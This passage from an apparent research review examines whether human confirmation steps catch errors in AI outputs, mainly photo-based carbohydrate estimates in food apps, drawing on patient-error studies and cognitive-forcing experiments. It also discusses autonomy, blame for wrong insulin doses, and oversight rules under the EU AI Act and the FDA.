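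No published trial appears to have repeated the UK experiment with human participants and 2026 models. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking for the missing symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients volunteer and what a model needs the "preformulation gap", and argues for testing whether models ask key questions before they advise. Asking isn't enough if the patient stops reading before the question, as a dizzy person might in an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026). The person describes the dizziness vaguely, and the chatbot gives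 general information, self-care tips and emergency warnings before asking for the details it needs.

### Facts that patients can check

Those details often decide a diagnosis. The argument for a preformulation gap draws on a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The woman with the rash can't confirm that it is harmless, but she can confirm that it started yesterday, that she has no fever and that she has been on a new antibiotic since Monday. She would also notice if the app had recorded the wrong arm.

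Patients already find errors of this kind in their medical records. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their doctors' notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note, 21.1% reported finding a mistake, and about two in five of those considered it serious. The patients' descriptions of very serious mistakes included these categories:

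| Type of mistake | Share of 356 descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | A record of lung cancer in someone who had never had it |
| Medical history | 23.9% | No mention of the hand pain that a pianist had come about |
| Medicines or allergies | 14.0% | An infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Tests and procedures | 8.4% | Two cancerous lymph nodes in a summary, three in the full report |
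| Wrong patient | 6.5% | Records mixed up with those of someone with the same name |
| Wrong side | 3.4% | The wrong eye listed for surgery |

Diagnosis is the largest category, but that doesn't necessarily mean patients can judge diagnoses. Neither the patient who had never had lung cancer nor the patient with the lymph nodes had to work out a diagnosis from symptoms. The first corrected a fact about her past, which took no skill in reading scans, and the second noticed that two documents disagreed.

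These figures don't show what share of errors patients catch, because nobody knows how many errors the notes contained. Only 21.7% of the invited patients answered the survey, and the researchers didn't check whether the reported mistakes were real. A smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, found that 26 of 210 patients had identified errors, but cautions that some reports may be disagreements with the doctor. A patient's correction is strong evidence about which eye hurts, but weaker evidence about something she might be embarrassed to admit, such as heavy drinking.

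Checking a medicine list is the closest task to using a food app's confirmation screen, because the patient starts with a list that software has filled in. In *Risk factors for clinically relevant deviations in patients' medication lists*, Van der Nat, Taks and colleagues (2022) had 155 patients at a Dutch hospital check a list drawn from national pharmacy records before admission. A pharmacy technician then compiled a separate list from the records and an interview. Only 23.9% of the patients' lists matched the technician's exactly, but 86.5% had no difference that the researchers considered clinically relevant.

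Patients who took eight or more medicines were more likely to have a relevant difference. So were those whose pharmacy sorted their tablets into a pouch for each dose, though only five patients used pouches. Because they never handled the separate boxes, these patients may have known which tablets they took without recognising the names on a list. The study compared only the finished lists, so it can't show how many errors the patients corrected or introduced.

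Doctors wrote or approved most of the records in these studies, but AI-drafted notes need corrections to similar facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of notes from 200 appointments, clinicians' most frequent edits included symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). A patient could check many of these entries, but not others, such as how certain the doctor was about a diagnosis or which medical terms fit her description.

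A clinic can have patients supply the facts without asking them to decide which diagnosis is right. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their histories and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the clinician. Safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing possible diagnoses helped patients tell the clinician what was wrong or just made them more convinced that they already knew.

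## Designs that help users catch errors

An app may get more useful information by asking patients questions they can answer than by urging them to look harder. For example, a patient can say when her rash appeared even if she can't judge whether it is harmless. Designers have also tried changing when users answer, what they see beside the output, and who does the checking.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

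The best-known test of having users decide before they see the AI's advice used photographs of meals. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers in the US to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate on each plate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

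Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
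| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people working without AI still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than a pause.

Across all the questions, forcing people to think did not clearly improve their accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if the advice appeared at once and 67% of the time with a forcing design, because they rejected more good advice. But the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 points to 19, so their approval was a better sign that the advice was right. If these rough rates held for a better model, a forcing design would lower overall accuracy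 once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

Because overall accuracy can hide a trade-off like this, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separately measured how well participants told cases apart and how readily they said yes. The experiment, with 290 people, compared AI recommendations with evidence shown without a recommendation.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the diagnostic trial with 70 clinicians, answering before seeing the AI's answer had no advantage over seeing it first.

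Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes, always before seeing the AI's suggestion. In 203 cases, a participant answered correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion, and in 94 of those the participant switched to a wrong answer. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time. The study shows that people often abandon an answer they have already recorded, but it can't show whether answering first protected anyone, because it had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first.

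Users also tend to find these designs more of a nuisance. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The people who most liked and trusted the system did worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its design by user ratings could easily pick the one that helps users least in catching errors.

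In a food log, asking users to make their own estimate before they see the model's is probably worth the effort only for a number with serious consequences, such as the carbohydrate total before an insulin dose. In that case, the app can also average the two estimates instead of discarding one, because the model's figure can't have anchored the user's.

### One question for five foods

Selective asking spares users from checking most entries, whereas deciding first adds work to every one. One prompt in *Open-KNEAD* has the model list every visible food with a weight and a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer can then use the ask-or-act rule to set the confidence below which the app asks the user to confirm. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, entries with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

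Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the woman's next lunch has five entries and that a question is worth asking if it removes at least 2 g of carbohydrate error on average. The expected gain is the size of the error multiplied by the net chance of a correction, which is the chance that she corrects a wrong entry minus the chance that she makes a right entry wrong by the same amount.

| Entry | Model's confidence | Carbohydrate error if wrong | Chance she fixes a wrong entry | Chance she spoils a right one | Expected gain from asking |
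|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, not breaded | 98% | 15 g | 95% | 0% | 0.3 g |
| Rice, 150 g | 50% | 20 g | 30% | 30% | 0 g |
| Broccoli | 95% | 3 g | 95% | 0% | 0.1 g |
| Apple | 97% | 5 g | 95% | 0% | 0.1 g |
| Cola, regular | 60% | 35 g | 98% | 0% | 13.7 g |

Only the cola is worth asking about. Asking "Regular or diet?" replaces five confirmations and keeps about 96% of the benefit of asking about everything. The rice has the lowest confidence, so a rule based only on confidence would ask about it first, but the user is as likely to make that entry worse as better. A single score for each food, as in the Open-KNEAD prompt, also can't show whether the name or the weight is uncertain.

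Selective asking does the most harm when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the user drank diet cola but the model is 97% sure that it was regular. The expected gain from asking falls to about 1 g, so the app doesn't ask and logs 35 g of sugar that she never drank. An ordinary confirmation screen would at least have shown her the entry.

Models' confidence scores are often unreliable. In *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, a model trained on cafeteria plates gave each weight estimate a range that should have contained the true weight 90% of the time. An estimate of 100 g came with a range of 74 to 135 g. The ranges contained the true weight for 90% of other plates from the same cafeteria, but for only 32% of studio photos of single foods and fewer than 1% of photos of meal trays. Recalibrating the ranges on studio photos as well restored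 coverage for those photos by nearly tripling the typical width, from 58 g to 156 g, but the ranges still missed the true weight for 93% of the trays. In Diabettech's carbohydrate test, Claude, a general-purpose model, made larger errors when its own confidence was high.

Developers therefore need to check the scores on photos like the ones their users take. An app can also measure how closely a photo resembles the model's training photos. In the same study, this measure flagged most of the unfamiliar photos, although it couldn't show how wrong any one estimate was. For diet drinks, milk and cooking oil, the safest rule may be to ask the user whatever the score, or to ask once and remember the answer.

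A user would need a kitchen scale to check the estimate for rice. When the researchers corrected the model using one photo of known weight for each food, its average error on the other photos of that food fell from about 43 g to 28 g. Those photos shared the same plate, angle and lighting, so someone who weighs her rice once at home would probably see a smaller improvement.

### "Was oil added?"

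When an app asks "Is this correct?", the user has to search the list for mistakes, including missing foods. If it asks "Was oil added?" instead, she only has to remember cooking the courgettes. She doesn't have to notice the error herself, so her answer depends much less on how carefully she reads the screen.

Bakar and colleagues tested questions of this kind on 100 meal photos and found no conclusive improvement in the nutrition estimates. Individual meals show how a question can help or hurt:

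| Question | Answer | Energy error before | Energy error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of meat is that? | Beef | 240 kcal | 112 kcal |
| How were the vegetables prepared? | Fried aubergine, steamed cauliflower | 390 kcal | 235 kcal |
| Are these egg whites or whole eggs? | Egg whites | 46 kcal | 139 kcal |
| How many strips of bacon did you eat? | Three | 101 kcal | 173 kcal |

The answers about eggs and bacon were correct, but the model's estimate of the whole meal then got worse. Bakar and colleagues suspect that the model had a wrong figure for three strips of bacon. Alternatively, two errors may have cancelled out in the earlier estimate, as the errors for milk and rice did in the example lunch.

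The test was also a poor match for real use because the researchers answered the questions themselves, and they often had to guess about food they had neither cooked nor eaten. Someone who had made the meal would know how they had prepared the vegetables, so the result reflects who answered more than how well specific questions work in general.

In the three-week trial of the app, six users logged 502 meals and snacks and received almost 1,800 questions, about three and a half per log. The largest group of questions (34%) was about amounts, which people often misjudge, and another 20% were about preparation and where the food came from. Users found the questions relevant but found answering them no easier than ordinary logging. They wanted to skip the questions for simple foods such as a banana, and one user who had typed a description complained about questions worded for a photo. A better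 version might ask less about amounts and more about preparation, such as the use of oil.

A question can also offer candidate answers. When Liu and colleagues tested their prototype, participants gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 for whether a suitable option was available, but they had ingredient cards that let them tell when the right answer was missing.

Leaving the correct answer off the list is more dangerous at home. Suppose the woman drank almond milk, but the app offers only skimmed, soya and oat milk, and she taps oat milk because it seems closest. A glass of oat milk might have about 12 g of carbohydrate, compared with 9 g for the whole milk on the original list and 1 g for the almond milk. Her choice makes the carbohydrate record less accurate, and the app treats the entry as confirmed by the user. A "none of these" button as prominent as the suggestions would help, as would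 an "I don't know" button for someone whose friend poured the drink.

### Explanations that save work

An explanation can help a user find an error if it makes the answer easier to check. AI Watchdog cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. In a maze, for example, tracing a marked route to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than finding a route.

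The explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment didn't reduce the work of checking the AI's suggestions. They showed how much carbohydrate each suggested replacement would remove and how similar it would taste. If the AI had overlooked the rice, these figures described replacements for some other food. To discover the mistake, participants had to find the main source of carbohydrate on the plate themselves, which was the original task.

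A reason can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the written explanations did for lay people judging skin photographs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people detect AI errors, found that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Visible sources and noticeable inconsistencies were more reliable aids to detecting errors. Sources make checking easier if the user opens them.

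By this standard, "the drink is white and opaque" is a useless explanation for labelling a drink as whole milk, because it is also true of almond milk. Outlining each recognised food on the photo would be more useful, since the woman could see at a glance if a bread roll had no outline. Showing 150 g of rice as "about one cup" would let her compare it with the cup and a half she remembers serving, though neither design would reveal the oil.

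Chen and colleagues tested several aids in groups of 18 people. They report that users were more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence, but did not improve significantly when questions prompted them to reflect on its suggestion. Those questions made people think harder but gave them no new facts. The paper contradicts itself about whether text or visual explanations helped, so it doesn't show which is better.

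### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest remedy to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with a made-up disease. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI made a recommendation for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

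| Experiment | Message | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | No accuracy figure | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
| | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The first experiment's design is often the most appealing to apply because an app could easily state its error rate. Participants who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who got no figure, without making more errors on samples where the AI was right. But the difference in results between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance, so the evidence for choosing one wording over the other is weak.

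The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second, but this time it did not significantly reduce errors while the AI was advising. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people working without AI. Participants in both AI groups followed the AI's wrong advice even though more than 80% of each group said they had noticed mistakes and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%.

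The warning may have weakened the habit people picked up from the AI. When they later worked alone, participants who had been warned misclassified 15% of those samples and participants who had not been warned misclassified 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

Blanchard and colleagues explain why a general warning might achieve so little. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A warning acts mainly on doubt and leaves the user to decide what to check. In one experiment they describe, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail, however, improved error detection in three kinds of task. A food app could show users what to check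 with a message such as "Photos can't show cooking oil or whether a drink is diet".

### Practice on planted errors

A seeded error with feedback shows the user a specific mistake she has just missed. Airport screeners already practise on seeded errors, but health researchers have mostly used them to measure detection, not to improve it. The closest test of seeded errors as a remedy, on the medical image-labelling platform, did improve detection. However, the workers there were labelling images of strangers' cells, which is a very different task from confirming a record of one's own meal.

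Seeing an AI make mistakes early might also help users catch errors. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the beginning followed its advice less, but they warn that a bad first impression can also discourage people from using a useful system.

Planting errors is harder in a food log than in an airport scanner. The app needs the right answer to plant an error, and it asks the woman about her lunch mainly because it doesn't have that answer. It could alter an entry that came from a barcode, but she would be practising on the entries that least need checking. It could also show her a practice photo of a meal with known contents, but she would have no memory of cooking it. Either exercise might teach her to read the list more carefully, but wouldn't give her much practice at remembering the oil.

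### A second model as auditor

Software can also check the record before the user sees it. In *Improving Image-Based Nutrition Estimation Through Multimodal Food-Item Verification and Recovery*, Yue, Coburn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in October 2026 on 2,448 meal photos. A model first lists the visible foods, and separate software outlines each one. The model then identifies the food in each outlined area and judges whether the outline is good enough for estimating a portion. Next, it reviews the whole photo for gaps and omitted foods, and the software searches once more for the omitted foods. The model checks the results without being given the name of the food the software searched for, so it can't simply repeat that name.

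The audit added few missing foods, changing the number of foods on the lists by at most 0.14% of the reference total. The researchers checked 150 meals per model by hand and found that the share of foods the lists named correctly rose from 93.0% to 94.3% for Google's Gemma 4 and from 87.2% to 87.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

The full system estimated weight better than a single look at the photo did, with both models and on both sets of photos. Energy estimates improved on one set, where Qwen's average error fell from 139 to 97 kcal, but got slightly worse on the other, where it rose from 166 to 173 kcal. The full system also looked up foods and portions differently, so these changes aren't the effect of the audit alone.

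In a final pass, apparently the same model rated whether each list covered everything visible. The rating was "complete" for 77% of Qwen's meals but only 55% of Gemma's. Qwen's lists also had more errors. Although the hand-checked meals all had this top rating, Qwen's final lists failed to correctly name 12% of the foods in them, compared with 6% for Gemma's.

The basic weakness of a machine audit is that it detects errors only where the auditing model's answer differs from the first, so a mistake that both models make looks like a confirmed fact. Two models are likely to share mistakes if they were trained on similar photos, and the risk is greater when one model does both jobs. In Liu and colleagues' prototype, GPT-5.4 produces the record and also runs the four reviewers that suggest corrections.

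Even a perfect second check of a meal photo would miss errors about facts that the photo doesn't show, such as the type of milk. Suppose a month of meal records contains 100 errors, 60 that the photos could reveal and 40 that they couldn't. An auditor that catches half of the visible errors leaves 70 in the record, and one that catches all of them still leaves 40. If the app then labels the record "double-checked", the user has less reason to look for the errors that only they can find.

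An auditor can still help with those errors by proposing questions instead of corrections. People often fry courgettes, so if the list includes courgettes but no oil, the auditor can suggest asking the person who cooked them whether they used any, without having to determine the answer itself.

The table matches each design to the failure it addresses.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
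|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Accepting an output without thinking about it | Mixed: fewer wrong answers followed in one meal experiment, but no gain in overall accuracy and no benefit in psychiatric judgements |
| Selective asking | Wearing users out with questions about correct entries | Weak: the case rests mainly on calculation, and models' confidence scores are often unreliable |
| Specific questions | Overlooking facts that the photo can't show | Weak: large gains and losses on individual meals, inconclusive overall |
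| Candidate answers | Knowing what is wrong but struggling to enter the correction | Moderate for saving effort, weak for accuracy when the right answer is missing |
| Explanations | Having no quick way to check an answer | Moderate: they help when they make checking easier, but can make wrong answers more convincing |
| General warnings | Assuming that the AI is right | Mixed: the same message worked in one experiment and not clearly in the next |
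| Warnings about specific weaknesses | Not knowing where to look | Promising but limited |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Missing errors because they are rare | Moderate for visual search, with little bearing on patients' own records |
| A second model | Slips that another look at the photo would reveal | Weak: small gains in naming foods, and shared errors survive |

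## Whether confirmation protects autonomy and who answers for the error

Even if a confirmation step catches few errors, a developer might defend it by arguing that people should decide what goes into a record about their own bodies. Judging that defence requires a definition of autonomy precise enough to show when a confirmation screen fails to support it.

### Four parts and three screens

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy to cover motives, freedom to act and understanding. That definition is hard to apply to a confirmation screen, so it helps to divide autonomy into four parts that a developer can test.

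The user has the last word if no entry takes effect without her agreement and the app doesn't change entries after she approves them. A developer can test this by comparing saved records with what users approved. She understands what she is approving if she can say, a minute later, which milk and how much rice she accepted. She has a workable way to refuse or change an entry if she can get the record she wants in reasonable time once she knows about an error. She is free from unwanted burden if she can skip questions or turn them off and still use the rest of the app.

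Suppose the woman with the lunch tray could get any of three screens. The first lists the four foods, each already ticked. The second lists them in editable fields. The third displays the question "What's in the glass, and did you fry anything?" before it shows her a list, then records her answers.

| | Pre-ticked list | Editable list | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Yes, since the record waits for her tap | Yes | Over the milk and the oil, but the app sets the grams |
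| Understanding | She can approve it without reading a line | She sees names and weights, but can't judge whether 54 g of carbohydrate is right | She knows what she told the app, but not how it will use her answer |
| Refusing or changing | She can remove the milk but not replace it | She can fix the milk if she finds the right entry, but can only guess at the rice | She can answer freely or say that she doesn't know |
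| Burden | One tap | One tap if she changes nothing, about a minute if she corrects it | Typing or speaking at every meal |

The pre-ticked list gives her very limited control over the record, because if she unticks the whole milk, her diary shows a lunch without a drink. The open question gives her the most freedom to describe the milk but also takes the most work. Someone who logs meals out of curiosity may reasonably prefer the pre-ticked list, and an app that makes her confirm every item to protect her autonomy overrides that preference.

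### Why her decision might be enough

The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on users being accurate. A user's record describes her body and habits, and she lives with the advice that follows from it, so she should control it even if she sometimes does so badly. Doctors accept similar reasoning when they let a competent patient refuse a treatment that would probably help.

If confirmation is meant to protect a user's autonomy, a low error rate is the wrong standard. A user might leave a slice of birthday cake out of her food diary because she doesn't want to discuss it with her dietitian. This makes the record less accurate, but she has decided what to share.

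Users do sometimes exercise this control. In the SNAQ trial, participants followed the app's carbohydrate figure in only about a fifth of cases.

But a patient's refusal of treatment counts because the patient knows what the doctor is offering. If the woman taps "Log" without noticing the whole milk, she hasn't decided anything about the milk. The argument supports a confirmation step only if she understands what is on the screen and has a practical way to change it.

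### Defaults that steer the answer

When a user doesn't choose an answer, the pre-filled one is recorded. The woman may accept 150 g of rice because changing it takes effort, because she reads the figure as a recommendation, or because she has no opinion. In the cookie-banner experiment, fewer people rejected tracking when the "reject all" button was in a settings menu, although moving the button gave them no new reason to want tracking.

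The preamble to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation rules out pre-ticked boxes as a form of consent. That rule concerns permission to use personal data, so it doesn't prohibit a pre-ticked food list, but the same reasoning applies because leaving a tick in place is poor evidence of a decision.

A developer could measure how much the default steers users by showing a random half of them 150 g of rice and the other half 200 g, for identical bowls. If users decided for themselves, both halves would save the same average weight. If the averages are 160 g and 200 g, the 50 g difference in the default has produced a 40 g difference in the records, so the default has supplied about 80% of the answer.

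Users may be right to give the default some weight. In the earlier example with two independent estimates of the rice, the best combination gave the model's figure 69% of the weight. But following the default is sensible only if it is an honest estimate. A company that wanted users to feel pleased with their progress could set every default portion slightly low, and many users would leave it unchanged.

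Defenders of defaults can reply that no screen is neutral, since an empty field also steers people towards round numbers or towards not logging the meal. A fairer test is whether the user would still accept the default if she knew how the app had chosen it, and whether she can change it about as easily as she can accept it. SNAQ came close to passing the second part, because participants had to type a number into their pumps whether they accepted the default or changed it.

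Steering can also affect what people believe. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. A user who sees "150 g" beside her rice every day for a year might come to believe that her usual bowl holds that much. She would then give the app's answer even when asked an open question.

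### Feeling in control

People can feel more in control of a record without making it more accurate. Participants in the Emory study were more confident in the records they made with the prototype, but their carbohydrate errors were about as large as with search and edit.

The feeling still has some value, because a person who finds an app less frustrating may keep using it, and living with diabetes is hard enough without a tool that makes her feel helpless. But user ratings can't replace a test of whether she can get the record she wants. Extra confidence could also make her less likely to question a wrong figure, which matters if she doses insulin from the record.

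### When checking food does harm

For some people, the main problem with a confirmation step is that it makes them think about food again. In *Bridging the Gap in Carbohydrate Counting With a Mobile App*, Housni, Katz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 196 Canadians with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 and over. In written answers, participants feared eating disorders linked to a fixation on food and suggested that technology could hide calorie information. Participants also described feeling judged when they ate sugary foods.

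The survey recorded fears and did not measure harm. Its participants were volunteers, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the concern is plausible. A person prone to restricting food could take "Is 150 g right?" as a reason to weigh the rice again, several times a day. People with type 1 diabetes can't easily avoid such figures, since 91% of respondents used carbohydrate counting to work out mealtime insulin.

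Removing the confirmation step might not help much if the app still displays a calorie total every evening. A more targeted change would be to hide the calories and keep the carbohydrate figure, which she needs for her insulin. The app could also ask only about the names of foods, or let her choose small, medium or large, which survey participants suggested to reduce the burden. Hiding figures gives her less information about what she is approving, so she should be able to choose whether to see them.

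### What she loses without the step

If an app saved its estimate and allowed no changes, the woman would have no say over a record about her own body. Her diary would list whole milk, and her dietitian might advise her to cut down on it. EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but a formal request is a clumsy way to correct one diary entry.

This is a good reason to let her change the record, but it doesn't show that the app must stop and ask her every time. A diary that saves automatically and lets her edit it later gives her control with less interruption. She may never look at the entry, but she may not read a confirmation screen either.

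A user who has already injected insulin based on an AI estimate cannot undo the dose by editing the estimate later. Respect for autonomy is therefore a much stronger reason to require confirmation before a dose than before an ordinary diary entry.

### Who answers for a wrong dose

Suppose the woman with diabetes confirms an estimate of 100 g for her 60 g meal, takes too much insulin and ends up in hospital. The app's log shows that the user confirmed 100 g at 12:31.

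An investigator will find the woman's decision more easily than the developer's. The developer may have queried the model once instead of five times, put the answer straight into the dose calculator, and given no sign that the estimate was uncertain. The developer could have tested the model on thousands of meals, whereas the woman could have prevented the overdose only by noticing a 40 g error in one meal. People in the Bern study misjudged much smaller canteen meals by 21 g on average.

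The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a command to close a valve. Operators thought it meant that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. An investigator could easily misread the app's log in a similar way, taking "User confirmed 100 g" as evidence that she had checked the amount when it shows only that she pressed a button.

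The idea of a crumple zone doesn't apply to every user who confirms an error. If the app lists whole milk and the user poured almond milk, she is best placed to notice, and it isn't unfair to hold her partly responsible for the entry. It is much less fair to hold her responsible for a carbohydrate total she can't judge, but a single confirm button for the whole screen makes her answerable for both.

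Her tap also doesn't settle who is legally liable. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective design even if the user confirmed the output. But courts in many places reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault, and the manufacturer could use the confirmation log as evidence that she was.

Blame could make a user check more carefully if she is able to check but doesn't bother, but it can't give her knowledge she lacks. In the experiment with company emissions figures, even a bonus for accuracy brought no improvement.

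Clinicians have training and a professional duty to check, so there is more reason to hold them responsible for what they sign. That reason disappears if their employer gives them no time to check, as with the insurance denials that doctors signed in about a second each.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects more broadly to policies that rely on human oversight. He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the checking the policies require. The policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

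Green's alternative moves the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The objection applies less well to a person checking her own lunch, because she knows what she poured, whereas an official reviewing an algorithm's decision usually has to work from a case file. But users in the Openfit experiment were much better at correcting food names than portions, so Green's pessimism still applies to portion estimates.

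People can also value an imperfect check without relying on it completely. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed two-thirds of the planted errors, but patients would have been worse off if nobody had caught the other third. Green could accept this and still object to a hospital that treats the physician's approval as its main protection against dangerous drafts.

Gathering evidence also costs money, and requiring a trial of every calorie counter's confirmation screen would be excessive, since most mistakes in a food diary do little damage. Requiring a trial is much easier to justify for software that suggests insulin doses, where one missed error can put someone in hospital.

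### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act and the US rules on medical devices treat similar-looking apps very differently. The table gives the likely position for five kinds of software, but a product's details and its maker's claims can change the answer.

| Software | Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply? | Is it a medical device in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Food diary for weight management | Generally not | No |
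| AI that estimates carbohydrate and suggests a patient's insulin dose | Probably, from 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| AI that diagnoses a patient's rash from a photo | Probably, from 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| AI that lists treatment options for a doctor, using written records | Probably, from 2 August 2028 | Not if it meets four conditions, including that the doctor can review the basis for the list |
| AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Usually, because the decision is urgent |

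Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

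These requirements correspond roughly to having the last word, understanding the output and being able to refuse it. Article 14 doesn't address the burden of constant checking. Its stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't mention autonomy.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment.

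An ordinary food diary is usually outside these categories because it isn't a medical device. A photo feature inside an insulin-dosing product could be covered as a "safety component". The European Union narrowed that term in 2026 to exclude functions that only provide convenience or assistance, but it still includes a component whose failure endangers someone's health. The photo feature seems to qualify if a wrong carbohydrate estimate would affect the dose, even if the maker advertises it as a convenience.

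Two exceptions could delay or weaken the requirement for medical devices. If a product model is already on the market before the rules apply, its maker can generally keep selling it without complying until its design changes significantly. The European Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14.

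The Act also suits clinical use better than home use. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, but this duty doesn't apply to someone using an app for personal purposes. The woman has no employer to train her or give her time to check, so she would have to rely on whatever the maker had built into the product.

Even in a clinic, the duty concerning automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can warn a radiologist about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist reads each day.

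Awareness may not be enough, since people in the warning experiments often followed an AI's wrong advice even after noticing its mistakes. Vicente and Matute note that current laws don't define what counts as adequate supervision or what skills a supervisor needs.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, which gives a regulator some basis for challenging a useless confirmation screen. But it sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require makers to test users with seeded errors. Technical standards could eventually add such a test.

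### What the FDA asks

US rules depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) lists software that records food for weight management as an example of a product that isn't a medical device. According to the guidance, the technology for recording food poses no safety risk that would require specific regulatory controls.

That judgement leaves out the eating disorders that people in the Canadian survey feared. The FDA's questions about risk cover whether a product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as lasers, that could be unsafe without controls. An app that claims to treat an eating disorder falls outside the wellness policy, but none of the policy's questions cover whether an app might contribute to one.

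According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the FDA generally chooses not to enforce device requirements for a food tracker that claims a healthy diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes, even though the claim mentions a disease. The FDA adds that being covered by this policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

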